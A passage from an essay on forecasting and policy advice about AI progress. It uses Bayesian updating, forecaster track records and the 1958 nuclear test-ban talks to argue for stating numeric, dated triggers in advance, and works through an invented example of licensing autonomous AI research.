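If METR's method would show such a speed-up one time in five when none had occurred, the probability rises only to 39 percent. That is still almost double her starting estimate, so she should take the revision seriously and pay for a second measurement at another company.

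She might also ask whether these forecasters tend to err in one direction. A good forecaster's next revision should be as likely to go one way as the other, because a forecaster who can predict its direction should already have made it. The group's three timeline updates between April and November all moved toward earlier dates, but three moves in the same direction, earlier or later, would happen by chance one time in four. The wider record is more worrying. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, AI experts and Todd himself had all expected slower progress. Both groups in the 2022 tournament had also underestimated progress. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

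### Naming the observation in advance

An adviser can make revision easier by stating at the start what would change the advice. The Geneva experts could have added to their report: "Our threshold rests on one explosion. If later tests produce signals half as strong, the threshold rises from 5 kilotons to about 12." The Hardtack II results would then have been an expected correction, and either side would have found it harder to portray them as a trick.

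Conditions without numbers don't work nearly as well. In August 1958, Eisenhower offered to extend the halt in testing year by year if the inspection system was "working effectively" and there was "satisfactory progress" on other arms control. The Soviet delegate kept asking what progress would be satisfactory. The Western delegates had no instructions on how to answer, and in January the two Western governments dropped the progress condition.

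Consider an invented example for AI. A minister is deciding whether companies should need a license before they let AI systems run research without human direction. The adviser thinks there is a 30 percent chance that AI-driven research is about to accelerate rapidly. She recommends against licensing for now, but would support it if the chance rose above 50 percent. She writes to the minister:

> By the end of February 2027, outside evaluators should measure the speed-up due to AI at three leading companies. If they find a speed-up of at least a factor of 2 at two or more companies, I will recommend licensing. If not, I will advise against it until the next measurement in May.

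She then has to check that the result could really change her mind. Suppose each company has a 70 percent chance of showing a factor of 2 or more if rapid acceleration is coming, and a 15 percent chance if it isn't. If the three results are independent, the chance that at least two reach the mark is

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³,

where *q* is the chance for each company. This comes to 78 percent if acceleration is coming and 6 percent if it isn't. Her estimate would rise from 30 to 85 percent if the mark is reached and fall to 9 percent if it isn't, so the test would settle her advice either way. With a single company, false alarms would happen 15 percent of the time instead of 6, and a positive result would raise her estimate only to 67 percent.

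The three results won't be fully independent if the same evaluators use the same method for all of them. All seven stations that recorded the Rainier test showed a fairly strong signal, and all their readings were too high. At least one of the companies should therefore have a different evaluator who uses a different method.

The date matters as much as the number. A careful year-long study would report in December 2027, which is probably too late if the AI Futures Project's forecast is right. The adviser should also say what she will recommend if no measurement arrives, because a company that expects an unwelcome result has a good reason to delay the evaluators' access. She might write that if fewer than two companies let the evaluators in by the end of January, she will recommend licensing until they do.
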